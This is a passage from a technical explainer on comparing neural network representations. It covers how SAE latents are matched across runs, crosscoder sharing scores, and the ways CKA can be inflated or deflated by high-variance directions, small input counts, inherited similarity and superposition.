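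PW-MCC = (1/n) · max Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|

where aᵢ and bⱼ are the decoder directions of a matched pair, the sum runs over all the pairs, and the maximum is over all one-to-one pairings. Despite its name, the score uses cosines between directions, not correlations between activations. If the numbers in the 3 × 3 table are cosines, PW-MCC is 2.25/3 = 0.75.

PW-MCC needs no threshold, but very different situations can produce the same value. The score is about 0.8 if 80% of latents have a perfect counterpart and the rest have none, and it is also 0.8 if every latent has a partner with a similarity of exactly 0.8. With a threshold of 0.9, the match rate would be 80% in the first case and 0% in the second. PW-MCC also takes the absolute value of each similarity, so it treats two latents with opposite decoder directions as identical. Because an SAE's latents are never negative, these two latents push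 the activations in opposite ways. Peng and colleagues keep the sign.

Song and colleagues tested PW-MCC on artificial data with known features. When the SAEs had exactly as many latents as there were features, PW-MCC rose during training along with each SAE's similarity to the true features. With 160 latents for 80 features, the average similarity to the true features was 0.95, but PW-MCC was only 0.77. They explain that spare latents allow several equally good ways to represent a feature, and different runs learn different ones. The averaging probably contributes too, because the comparison with the true features covers only the best 80 latents, while PW-MCC covers all 160. With 80 latents for 800 features, the average similarity was 0.75 and PW-MCC was 0.60. A low PW-MCC can therefore understate how well each SAE has captured the true features.

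They also checked whether latents with similar directions have similar meanings. For pairs of latents from Pythia-160M, a small language model, they generated an explanation of each latent and had another model rate the similarity of the two explanations from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58, 4.1 for those between 0.34 and 0.58, and 1.7 for those below about 0.11. Each average covers only 20 pairs, but the ratings drop steeply as cosine similarity falls.

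### How good a match chance can produce

A match is evidence of a shared feature only if unrelated units would rarely match as well. For decoder directions, chance is hardly a concern. The largest SAEs of Peng and colleagues have 131,072 latents, and one of the two embedding models has 4,096 dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. The best of 131,072 random directions is about 4.5 standard deviations above the average, at a cosine of about 0.07. *Rank-Extreme Association of Gaussian Vectors and Low-Rank Detection* (2013) gives a limit for the best cosine between a random direction and p others in d dimensions, however one arranges those others:

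√(1 − p^(−2/(d−1)))

The best cosine expected by chance here is 0.076, so a cosine of 0.7 cannot be luck. That figure assumes decoder directions are spread evenly, which real ones aren't, but even if they all lay within 400 of the 4,096 dimensions, the best cosine by chance would be only about 0.22.

The same calculation applies to correlations between activations, since a correlation is also a cosine, but the number of inputs replaces the number of dimensions. With 1,000 inputs, the best match among 131,072 unrelated neurons would correlate with a given neuron at about 0.14. This estimate assumes that each neuron's activity is spread over many inputs, whereas an SAE latent is zero on almost all of them.

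Suppose a sample contains 10,000 inputs and every latent in two SAEs fires on just one of them, at random. For any latent in the first SAE, about 13 of the second SAE's 131,072 latents fire on the same input, and each of these has a correlation of 1 with it. Most latents would then have a perfect match by chance, even under one-to-one matching. Using more inputs reduces these chance matches, as does leaving out latents that fire on only a few inputs.

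Activations can also correlate for reasons that have little to do with individual features. A neuron that detects wheels and one that detects faces will correlate if both respond more strongly to bright images. The random rotations in *Soft Matching Distance* provide a baseline for this, because they make the axes arbitrary and any match that remains comes from the overall geometry. For their SAEs trained on different texts, Peng and colleagues used a different baseline, matching the principal components of each collection, which are the perpendicular directions along which its embeddings vary most. At most 15% of these matched at 0.7, and the median was 1%, so similarity between the collections doesn't by itself explain the much higher rates for SAE latents.

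### Sharing scores from crosscoders

A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once, which removes the need for a separate matching step. The activations of both models feed into one list of latents, and each latent has one decoder direction for model A, dᴬ, and another for model B, dᴮ. If a latent helps to rebuild only A's activations, training should make dᴮ very short. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore classify latents by their relative decoder norm:

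R = ‖dᴬ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖)

A value of R near 1 means that the latent is exclusive to A, a value near 0 that it is exclusive to B, and a value near 0.5 that the models share it. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) instead subtract the length of dᴮ from that of dᴬ, divide by the larger length, and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. They call a latent exclusive below 0.1 or above 0.9 and shared between 0.4 and 0.6. If dᴮ is a fifth as long as dᴬ, their formula gives 0.9 but R is 0.83, so a cut-off chosen for one measure shouldn't be used for the other.

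A latent that counts as shared may have different directions in the two models. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, compared a base model with its fine-tuned version, which largely inherits the base model's axes. The cosine between a shared latent's two decoder directions was most often close to 1, but for some latents it was negative.

Joint training favours shared latents. If a latent reduces one model's reconstruction error by e and adds s to the sparsity penalty, an exclusive latent lowers the total loss by e − s, and a shared one lowers it by 2(e − s) because it has the same effect in both models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues argue that real models have far more features than a crosscoder has latents, so training favours the shared features. An exclusive latent has to fire more often than a shared one to lower the loss by the same amount.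 In their models, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared latents, and many responded to several unrelated things.

Jiralerspong and Bricken found the same bias on artificial data, where crosscoders learned exclusive features later in training than shared ones. In their comparison of Llama with Qwen, even the 500 latents most specific to Llama had an average R of only 0.89. To counter the bias, they reserve some latents for each model by fixing the other model's decoder direction at zero. On the artificial data, this recovered more of the truly exclusive features but usually mislabelled more latents as exclusive.

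The sparsity penalty can also cause the opposite error. In the original version, the penalty for a latent is its activation times the sum of its two decoder lengths. One shared latent with lengths of 1 and 1 incurs the same penalty as two exclusive latents with a length of 1 each, so the penalty does not favour the shared one. Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found pairs of latents, one exclusive to each version, with exactly the same direction. The penalty can also shrink a decoder direction to zero when one model uses a feature only weakly. Many supposedly chat-only latents also helped rebuild the base model's activations.

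These errors became much rarer with BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active latents instead of penalising all of them. Representing one feature with two latents then uses two of a limited number of places. The share of latents that a crosscoder labels "shared" depends so much on how it was trained that it is not a substitute for a match rate.

### Which differences each measure ignores

Many studies drop the one-to-one requirement and give each unit its best partner, even if another unit has the same partner. This many-to-one matching takes much less computation. For SAEs of equal size, it also matches nearly the same latents as one-to-one matching. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found a 97.8% overlap between the sets of latents matched under the two rules.

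Many-to-one matching can mislead when networks differ in width, however, because a wide enough network can look similar to almost any other. Khosla and Williams give an example in *Soft Matching Distance*. Networks X and Y have three neurons each and share none, while network Z has six neurons, copies of all those in X and Y. Under many-to-one matching, X and Y both match Z perfectly, although they don't match each other at all.

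Their alternative, soft matching, lets a unit match several partners but limits the weight each partner can receive. If the networks have Nₓ and N_y units, each unit of the first has a total weight of 1/Nₓ to distribute, and each unit of the second must receive a total of 1/N_y. The score is the highest weighted average of the correlations that these limits allow. In the example, each neuron of X has a weight of 1/3, but its copy in Z can receive only 1/6. The other 1/6 has to go to neurons with a correlation of 0, so the score is 0.5. For networks of equal width, soft matching gives the same result as one-to-one matching.

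The remaining measures compare whole representations. Procrustes analysis finds the rotation that brings one set of activations closest to the other. If both matrices are first centred and scaled to a norm of 1, and d is the distance that remains after rotation, then 1 − d²/2 is a similarity score from 0 to 1. CKA also ignores differences in rotation, offset and overall scale, but it doesn't fit a rotation. Linear regression allows any linear map. The table gives scores from all of these measures for two comparisons: the four-neuron network with its rotated copy, and the toy square with the rectangle three times as long as it is wide. The scores for matching are average correlations.

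| Measure | Differences between networks that it ignores | Rotated copy | Square and rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | Order of neurons | 0.5 | 1 |
| Soft matching | Also equal duplication of all neurons | 0.5 | 1 |
| Many-to-one matching | Also uneven duplication and extra neurons in the second network | 0.5 | 1 |
| Procrustes | Any rotation | 1 | 0.89 |
| CKA | Any rotation | 1 | 0.78 |
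| Linear regression | Any invertible linear map | 1 | 1 |

The measures run roughly from strictest to loosest, since every reordering of the neurons is a rotation and every rotation is a linear map. The order is only rough because matching by correlation ignores the scale of each neuron, while Procrustes and CKA do not.

### Testing the measures on known groups

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, asked which measures best recover groups that are known in advance. They took 35 image models trained on the same data and sorted them into families by architecture and training method. A good measure should give higher scores within a family than between families. They quantified this with d′, the difference between the two average scores divided by their typical spread:

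| Measure | d′ |
|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | 3.95 |
| CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | 2.09 |
| Two variants of CCA | 1.55 and 1.02 |

RSA correlates two tables of dissimilarities between inputs, and with suitable centring it is equivalent to CKA. Its scores separated convolutional networks from transformers only coarsely. Soft matching grouped standard convolutional networks well, but other kinds of model less well. Combining all the measures raised d′ to 12.42 and also grouped models trained without labels together, whatever their architecture.

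Wu and colleagues repeated the test on brain scans of four people who had looked at the same 1,000 photographs. A good measure should give higher similarity scores to the same visual region in different people than to different regions. RSA, CKA and soft matching again did better than the more flexible measures. RSA and CKA also came closest to reproducing the known order of the regions, from those that process simple edges to those that process whole objects.

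Among the measures that fit a mapping, the strictest separated the families best. Wu and colleagues conclude that flexible mappings erase what is distinctive about a family. Strictness can't be the whole explanation, since CKA and Procrustes ignore the same differences and still scored 3.91 and 2.96. The test is also weak evidence of how many neurons two networks share. Because d′ depends on the contrast between families, soft matching could separate them well even if only a few neurons in each network had a close match in any other network.

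## How a few high-variance directions can set the CKA score

Rotation can leave two networks without a single matching neuron, but every feature of one is still present in the other. CKA can also be high when features are missing. It gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot, so two networks that agree on a few such directions can have a high CKA score even if they disagree on all the rest.

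### How variance enters the formula

Because rotation doesn't affect CKA, we can rotate each network until its neurons lie along its principal components, the perpendicular directions in which its activations vary most. The neurons within each network are then uncorrelated. Let λᵢ be the variance of neuron i in the first network, μⱼ the variance of neuron j in the second, and rᵢⱼ the correlation between them. The dot product of their centred columns is n · rᵢⱼ · √(λᵢμⱼ). Squaring these products and cancelling the n's gives

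CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ rᵢⱼ² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ²)

Kornblith and colleagues used this form to compare CKA with CCA. Each pair of directions contributes its squared correlation multiplied by both variances. For layers of equal width, setting every variance to 1 would give a version of CCA, in which all directions count equally.

Suppose two networks have 100 principal components each. The first component has a variance of 100 and is the same in both networks. The other 99 have a variance of 1 each and don't correlate with anything in the other network. Only the shared direction contributes to CKA's numerator, which is 100 × 100 = 10,000. The denominator is 100² + 99 × 1² = 10,099, so CKA is about 0.99. Yet the networks share 1% of their directions and about half of their variance. Linear regression and Procrustes, which weight directions by variance rather than variance squared, both give 0.50. CCA gives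 0.01.

The score rises quickly with the variance of the one shared direction:

| Variance of the shared direction | Share of total variance | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 3% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.50 |
| 30 | 23% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.99 |

Linear CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance, so one shared direction can set most of the score. Suppose two networks each have 100 directions, one large and 99 small ones of equal variance. If they share only the large direction, it needs just about 9% of the total variance to give a CKA of 0.5. If all 100 directions had equal variance, the networks would have to share 50 of them to get the same score. The weighting can also hide similarity. If the large direction had 100 times the variance of each small one, and the networks shared only the 99 small ones, CKA would be 99/10,099, or about 0.01.

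If each direction is a feature, the second network lacks 99 of the first network's 100 features, and no linear readout can recover them from it. CKA also stays high, at 0.995, between the first network and a copy of it with the 99 small directions removed.

*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) derives a related result for small changes of any kind. When a representation changes slightly, its CKA with the original falls only with the square of the size of the change. For example, if a layer's neurons are uncorrelated and each receives independent noise a tenth as large as its own variation, CKA falls only from 1 to 0.99.

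### What trained networks share

Kornblith and colleagues examined which directions account for the high scores of real networks. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and took the principal components of one. They multiplied each component by both networks' Gram matrices and compared the products. If the two networks represent a component in the same way, both products have the same direction and length.

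The products agreed only for the largest components. In the last pooling layer, which has 64 neurons, the shared part had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes in CIFAR-10. It's unclear from this analysis whether the other 54 or so dimensions contain unshared features or little more than noise.

Low-variance components can carry useful information, however. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier experiments that removed such components from a representation. The CKA score hardly changed, even when linear probes became much less accurate.

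A few directions can also drive the CKA score in language models. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) compares neighbouring layers of LLaMA-2 chat models. CKA dropped sharply at layers 4 and 12, and so did the similarity of the top three principal components, as measured by CCA. The similarity of the top ten components didn't show this pattern. Each comparison is within one model, so the results don't show how many directions two separate models share.

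### How a few inputs can create a large direction

A handful of unusual inputs can give a direction a large variance. If 9,999 inputs are each at a distance of 1 from the average and one is at a distance of 100, that one contributes as much variance as all the others together. The variance it contributes also lies in a single direction, while the variance from the others may be spread over hundreds.

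Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, found this effect in large image classifiers. Plots of CKA between all pairs of layers in such a network often show a large block of consecutive layers that look nearly identical. In these layers, the first principal component accounts for most of the variance, so the CKA between two layers is approximately the squared cosine similarity between their first components.

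A small group of similar-looking images created that component. Their activations lay orders of magnitude further along it than the median image's. In one training run the images had blue backgrounds, and in another run of the same architecture they had white ones. Plain blue squares activated the first network even more strongly than the original photographs did, but plain white squares did not. Leaving out the most extreme 10% of images removed the block in all three runs that Nguyen and colleagues examined, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough.

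These images raised CKA between layers of the same network, because the same images dominated every layer in the block. But they lowered CKA between networks trained from different random starts, because different images dominated each network.

Davari and colleagues worked out how far one input can lower the score. Take a representation and a copy of it, and move a single input x further and further away in the copy. CKA between the two approaches

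(1/(n − 1)) · (‖x‖² / average squared length) · √d

where lengths are distances from the average before the move, and d is the effective dimension, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ². The effective dimension equals the number of directions if all have equal variance and is smaller if a few dominate. In the network with one variance of 100 and 99 variances of 1, it is only 3.9. With 10,000 inputs, an effective dimension of 100 and an input of average length, the limit is about 0.001, although the other 9,999 inputs haven't moved relative to one another.

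Davari and colleagues confirmed this on a small CIFAR-10 network, though they had to move the single image a long way. Moving a whole class had the same effect at shorter distances. They chose a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes, so the same linear classifier labelled over 90% of images correctly before and after the move, while CKA fell towards 0.

### Changing the score but not the behaviour

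Davari and colleagues also took a CIFAR-10 classifier with 85.9% accuracy and trained it further to keep its original outputs while bringing the CKA scores between its layers close to targets they chose. Accuracy was 85.5% when they raised the similarity of all layers and 85.4% when they lowered it. It also stayed above 85% when they made the plot of CKA scores look like a Christmas tree or a carrot.

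In the network with raised scores, training had moved the last hidden layer's representations of some images in one class far from those of all other images. This raised the scores through the same weakness in CKA that the theorem describes, although nobody had specified that method.

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, lowered CKA in another way, using a method called stitching. Stitching connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trainable layer, to test whether the combined network still works. The team stitched a network to itself, starting with a layer that left the activations unchanged, then trained that layer to lower CKA between its input and output while keeping the network accurate. CKA fell below 0.7 and accuracy stayed essentially the same. CKA at the join was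 higher, averaging 0.92, when they stitched separately trained ResNets together.

A similar result can occur in language models. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes language models trained to have low CKA with one another in the hope that they would learn different things. Their outputs remained very similar, and the gradients of their prediction loss still had a high CKA. The work calls the solution pathological.

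These experiments show that neither a high nor a low score guarantees much about behaviour. Because the researchers deliberately optimised for misleading scores, the experiments don't measure how often ordinary training produces them. Davari and colleagues write that some of the troublesome changes may not arise in many applications. Nguyen and colleagues' dominant images are better evidence about ordinary training because nobody was trying to produce them.

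### Inflation from too few inputs

CKA also has a bias that depends on the number of inputs. The diagonal of a Gram matrix contains the dot product of each input's activation vector with itself, which is never negative. If two layers have many more neurons than inputs, and their activations are random, the activation vectors within each layer are almost perpendicular to one another. Both Gram matrices then have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so CKA is high even if the representations are unrelated.

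*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* gives an approximate formula for the CKA score of two unrelated random matrices. If both matrices have n rows (inputs) and p columns (neurons), the formula simplifies to p/(p + n + 1). With 1,024 inputs, the expected CKA is 0.09 for 100 neurons, 0.50 for 1,024 neurons and 0.91 for 10,240 neurons.

Debiased CKA removes the diagonal entries of the similarity matrices and corrects the rest, so that unrelated representations score 0 on average, though individual scores can be slightly negative. This correction matters in neuroscience, where recordings are expensive and inputs are few. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* compares image classifiers with brain scans of people looking at 720 images. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher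 when images were paired with the correct brain responses than when the pairing was shuffled. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled pairing and slightly positive for the correct one. With magnetic recordings of brain activity, debiased CKA was about zero even for the correct pairing.

For real layers, the chance score depends less on the number of neurons than on the effective dimension. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average score after randomly shuffling the inputs of one network:

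√(d₁d₂) / (n − 1)

where d₁ and d₂ are the effective dimensions of the two representations on those inputs. With 1,024 inputs, the two networks that share one large direction would have a chance score of only about 0.004. Their CKA of 0.99 is therefore almost unaffected by sampling bias, and debiasing would leave it nearly unchanged. More inputs wouldn't help either. The score is an accurate measurement of a quantity that depends mostly on one direction.

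### Similarity inherited from the inputs and from earlier layers

Two networks can also arrange inputs similarly because some inputs are already similar to each other. Two photographs of a blue sky have similar pixels, and the first layers of almost any network will place them close together. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, made two random networks by adding a lot of noise to the weights of a trained ResNet. CKA between their first layers was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the original trained network and a copy fine-tuned on a related task.

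The correction, deconfounded CKA, finds the multiple of the raw inputs' Gram matrix that best fits each network's Gram matrix, subtracts it, and compares what is left. The score for the random pair fell to 0.43 and the score for the trained pair to 0.72, which reversed their order. This demonstration used only 20 images, which may have contributed to the original score of 0.99.

In a larger test, Cui and colleagues checked whether ordinary CKA and deconfounded CKA could each distinguish pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, deconfounded CKA identified every trained pair, while ordinary CKA identified either none or 28%, depending on how they made the random networks. In the last four blocks, neither measure identified more than a few trained pairs.

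Davari and colleagues also found relatively high CKA between the early layers of a normally trained network, a network trained on random labels and an untrained network, even though the networks' filters looked very different. But Kornblith and colleagues reported much lower similarity between trained and untrained networks than between trained ones, so the size of the effect evidently varies with the network and the layer.

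Residual connections cause another kind of inherited similarity, between layers of the same model. Each transformer layer only adds an update to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers share most of their content. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) analyses an idealised model in which all updates have the same covariance and updates from different layers are uncorrelated. CKA between layer ℓ and a later layer m is then ℓ/m. Layers 20 and 21 would score 0.95 even though the update at layer 21 is uncorrelated with the previous 20.

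Gahtan and colleagues combine the scores of all pairs of layers into an effective depth, which is 1 if all the layers are identical and equals the number of layers if they have nothing in common. In the idealised model, it stays below 2 however many layers there are. They measured 16 language models, and 15 had an effective depth 20% to 44% below the idealised value, mainly because real updates are correlated. The gap depended more on model family than on size. It was 40% to 41% for the OLMo 2 models and 23% to 28% for the Pythia models. The exception, Gemma 3 12B, matched the pattern of the others after the researchers removed the largest principal component from each layer. They warn against concluding that layers are wasted.

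Convolutional networks with residual connections show the same pattern. *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (2021) finds high CKA between neighbouring layers when the activations come from just after each residual addition, and much lower CKA when they come from inside the blocks that compute the updates. Residual connections also keep the axes the same from layer to layer, but no such connection links separately trained models. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) reports that most inputs have similar activation vectors in adjacent transformer layers, which wouldn't happen if each layer rotated them.

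### Does similarity grow with model size?

These biases affect a prominent claim. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that as models become more capable, their representations converge, even between image models and text models. Its main evidence is neighbour overlap, which is the fraction of an input's k nearest other inputs that two models have in common, averaged over all inputs. The measure ignores how far away the neighbours are. Early attempts with CKA had shown only a very weak trend.

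Larger models tend to be wider and deeper, and both width and depth can raise CKA by chance. Width can raise the score of each pair of layers, as described above. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so a deeper model has more chances of a high score.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrects for both by calibration. It repeatedly shuffles the inputs of one model, recalculates the highest score each time, and sets a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The original score s then becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ. Across 204 pairs of image and language models, calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The proposed explanation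 is that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

Shi and colleagues argue that calibration may have removed the trend. The chance score for neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) for every pair of layers, but for CKA it grows with effective dimension. The threshold for the highest score therefore tends to depend on the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair with the highest actual score. For example, if a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10 and a large one scores 0.35 with a threshold of 0.20, their calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.19, so the small model now scores higher.

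They measured the correlation between CKA and model size in four families of language models, before and after calibrating the highest score:

| Family | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. The trend also persisted under debiased CKA, whose chance score is zero for every pair of layers. Shi and colleagues conclude that convergence in overall geometry is still an open question. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results are weak on their own because each covers only three model sizes.

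Neighbour overlap depends on how many inputs are compared. In Shi and colleagues' tests with k = 10, the median overlap between image and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the number of images rose from 256 to 16,384. With more images, the ten nearest are closer, so the test is stricter. Normalising the activations differently also reversed the BLOOMZ trend for both measures, from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap and from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA. Rotation doesn't change which inputs are neighbours, so a high overlap is no better evidence than a high CKA that two models share individual features.

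### Do high-variance directions matter most?

One defence of CKA's weighting is that high-variance directions matter more to the rest of the network. If a later neuron gives equal weight to two directions with variances of 100 and 1, it gets 100 times as much variance from the first. To give both the same influence, it would need a weight ten times as large for the second, and many training methods penalise large weights.

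Kornblith and colleagues add that distances between activations, which depend mainly on the large components, are useful in practice. For instance, programs that transfer the style of one picture to another rely on them. A measure that ignores variance would score two networks that agree only on their largest components the same as two that agree only on their smallest. The finding of ten shared dimensions in the CIFAR-10 networks is consistent with this defence, because a classifier with ten classes needs about that many.

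But a direction's variance doesn't reliably indicate its importance. The next layer can ignore a large direction if its weights are perpendicular to it. Nguyen and colleagues eliminated the block structure by penalising the dominant component during training, and the networks generalised no worse. The dominant component in those layers mostly reflected background colour, and the networks evidently didn't need it to be so large.

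Csiszárik and colleagues tested the connection more directly by stitching networks together through a layer that could pass on only 4, 8 or 16 directions. In one version, they chose the directions that best reproduced the second network's activations, which favours high variance. In the other, they trained the layer to keep the combined network accurate. With the same number of directions, the combined network was clearly more accurate when the layer was trained this way, so the directions that mattered most for the task were not simply those with the highest variance.

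Measures that depend less on large distances don't always outperform CKA. Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, replace CKA's kernel with one that counts only each input's nearest neighbours and gives every input the same total weight. Moving one cluster of points away from another lowers CKA but hardly affects their measure. On the ReSi benchmark, their measure did better than CKA for image models, but CKA was the best for language models.

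A simple check is to remove the largest principal components from both networks and compute CKA again, as Gahtan and colleagues did for layers of the same model. In the example with one shared direction, removing it lowers the score from 0.99 to 0. If the score of two real networks stays high, their similarity extends beyond those components. Giving every direction equal weight would overcorrect, because it turns CKA into CCA, which weights noise as heavily as signal. CCA did no better than chance in Kornblith and colleagues' layer test on convolutional networks.

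## How superposition separates CKA from feature overlap

In the examples so far, each network's features lay in perpendicular directions. In superposition the directions overlap, so CKA depends on how they overlap as well as on which features the networks share. Two networks can therefore encode exactly the same features and still get a low CKA score.

### What CKA measures when features overlap

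Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, study this effect in a simple model. Each input has a list z of f feature values, most of them zero. A network with p neurons, where p is smaller than f, turns this list into activations:

y = Az

Each column of the encoding matrix A is one feature's direction in activation space. Two networks that share all their features have the same z but different encoding matrices, A and B. In the model, the inputs are drawn independently, and the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which we can set to 1.

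The dot product of the activations for inputs i and j is then

yᵢ · yⱼ = zᵢᵀ (AᵀA) zⱼ

The middle matrix, G = AᵀA, contains the dot product of every pair of feature directions. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the directions, and its off-diagonal entries measure how much the features interfere with one another, so we call it the interference matrix.

Let Z be the table of feature values, with one row per input and one column per feature. The Gram matrices of the two networks are ZG_AZᵀ and ZG_BZᵀ. The numerator of CKA is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, which equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ZG_AZᵀZG_BZᵀ. Moving the last factor of a product to the front doesn't change its trace, so the feature values matter only through ZᵀZ, the dot products between columns of Z. For uncorrelated features with a variance of 1, ZᵀZ approaches n times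 the identity matrix as the number of inputs n grows. The numerator becomes n²⟨G_A, G_B⟩. The denominator simplifies in the same way, and the factors of n² cancel:

CKA ≈ ⟨G_A, G_B⟩ / (‖G_A‖ ‖G_B‖)

With enough inputs, CKA is therefore the cosine similarity of the two interference matrices. It is 1 if the feature directions have the same angles and relative lengths in both networks, and lower otherwise.

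For example, suppose two networks each encode the same three features in two neurons. In the first, neuron 1 outputs feature 1 minus feature 3, and neuron 2 outputs feature 2. In the second, neuron 1 outputs feature 1, and neuron 2 outputs feature 2 minus feature 3. Both interference matrices have three 1s on the diagonal, but the first has a −1 for features 1 and 3, and the second has a −1 for features 2 and 3. Each −1 appears twice because the matrices are symmetric. The numerator is 3 and each norm is √5, so CKA is 0.6. If the features are never negative and are rarely active together, the signs of the neurons' outputs still show which feature is active in either network.

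### The same 1,000 features in 100 neurons

The score can fall much further when there are many features. Liu and colleagues consider two encoding matrices with random entries, drawn independently of each other. If the entries have an average of 0, a variance of σ² and a fourth moment of μ₄ (the average of their fourth powers), the expected CKA is approximately

pσ⁴ / ((p + f − 2)σ⁴ + μ₄)

For normally distributed entries, μ₄ is 3σ⁴, and the formula becomes p/(p + f + 1). Two networks that each encode the same 1,000 features in 100 neurons would therefore have a CKA of 100/1,101, or about 0.09. Liu and colleagues later use p + f − 2 as the denominator, which gives 0.0911 instead of 0.0908.

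The score is so low because there are far more pairs of features than features. If each direction has a length of about 1, the 1,000 diagonal entries of the two interference matrices agree and add about 1,000 to both the numerator and the denominator. The other 999,000 entries are typically about 0.1 in size and have random signs. Their products largely cancel in the numerator, but their squares add about 10,000 to the denominator. The score is therefore roughly 1,000/11,000.

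Liu and colleagues checked the formula in simulations with 1,000 features, with 2 to 64 active on each input. The scores, averaged over 200 random pairs of encoding matrices for each setting, closely matched the predictions.

Linear regression doesn't solve the problem, even though it is more flexible than CKA. Each network keeps only 100 of the feature space's 1,000 dimensions, and the two networks keep different ones. A regression from one network's activations to the other's would explain only about 10% of the variance, because that is the average share that 100 random dimensions capture of another 100. Superposition differs in this way from rotation, which leaves both CKA and the regression's R² at 1.

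### How a pair that shares less can score higher

Now suppose that each network has f features but the two share only some of them. Unshared features add nothing to the numerator, so the expected score is the earlier one multiplied by the fraction shared. For networks with 1,000 features each, this gives:

| Features shared | Neurons per network | Expected CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 0.09 |
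| 50% | 300 | 0.12 |
| 30% | 500 | 0.10 |

The pair that shares all its features has the lowest CKA score because its features are the most compressed. Liu and colleagues call this rank inversion and found it in simulations where networks shared between 70% and 100% of their features. They fixed the number of neurons in one network and varied it in the other. Some pairs that shared only part of their features scored higher than a pair that shared all of them but had fewer neurons in its second network.

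Compression may also help explain why larger models tend to have higher CKA scores. If two models share the same 1,000 features, increasing the neurons in each from 100 to 500 raises the expected score from 0.09 to 0.33. Liu and colleagues suggest this explanation, which requires the number of features to grow more slowly than the number of neurons.

Overlapping directions can also raise CKA. Suppose two networks each have 100 features, with directions of length 1, and share 30 of them. If all the directions within each network are perpendicular, CKA is 0.30. But if both networks place the 30 shared features in a cluster, where any two have a cosine similarity of 0.7, those features contribute 30 + 870 × 0.49, or about 456, to both the numerator and the denominator. If the 70 unshared features stay perpendicular to all the others, they add only 70 to the denominator. CKA is then 456/526,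 or 0.87, though the networks still share only 30% of their features. The cluster raises CKA because it creates a shared direction with a large variance.

A pair of networks with a higher CKA therefore doesn't necessarily share more features than a pair with a lower one. To infer feature overlap from CKA, one would also have to know how each network arranges its features.

### When sparse features can be recovered

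A low score is misleading only if the compressed activations still contain the features. With 100 neurons and 1,000 unknown feature values, infinitely many lists z would produce the same activations. But if few features are active at a time, usually only one of those lists is sparse. Compressed sensing, the mathematical theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives two conditions for exact recovery. First, at most k features may be active on any input, where k is much smaller than f. Second, the encoding must roughly preserve distances between sparse lists, so that no two produce nearly the same activations. Random encodings very probably meet the second condition if the number of neurons is at least some constant times k ln(f/k).

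For 1,000 features with ten active at a time, k ln(f/k) is about 46. The example has 100 neurons, about twice that number, so recovery is plausible despite the CKA of 0.09. This formula alone can't give a more definite answer, because the exact constant is unknown.

The number of neurons needed also depends on the recovery method. The standard method is nonlinear and searches for the list z that reproduces the activations with the smallest sum of absolute values. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that linear readouts need many more neurons. The number must grow almost as fast as k² if the readouts have to work for every possible combination of k active features. Each active feature interferes with the readout of every other feature, and in the worst case all the interference has the same sign, so it adds up. To keep the total below some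 error ε, each feature's contribution has to stay below about ε/k.

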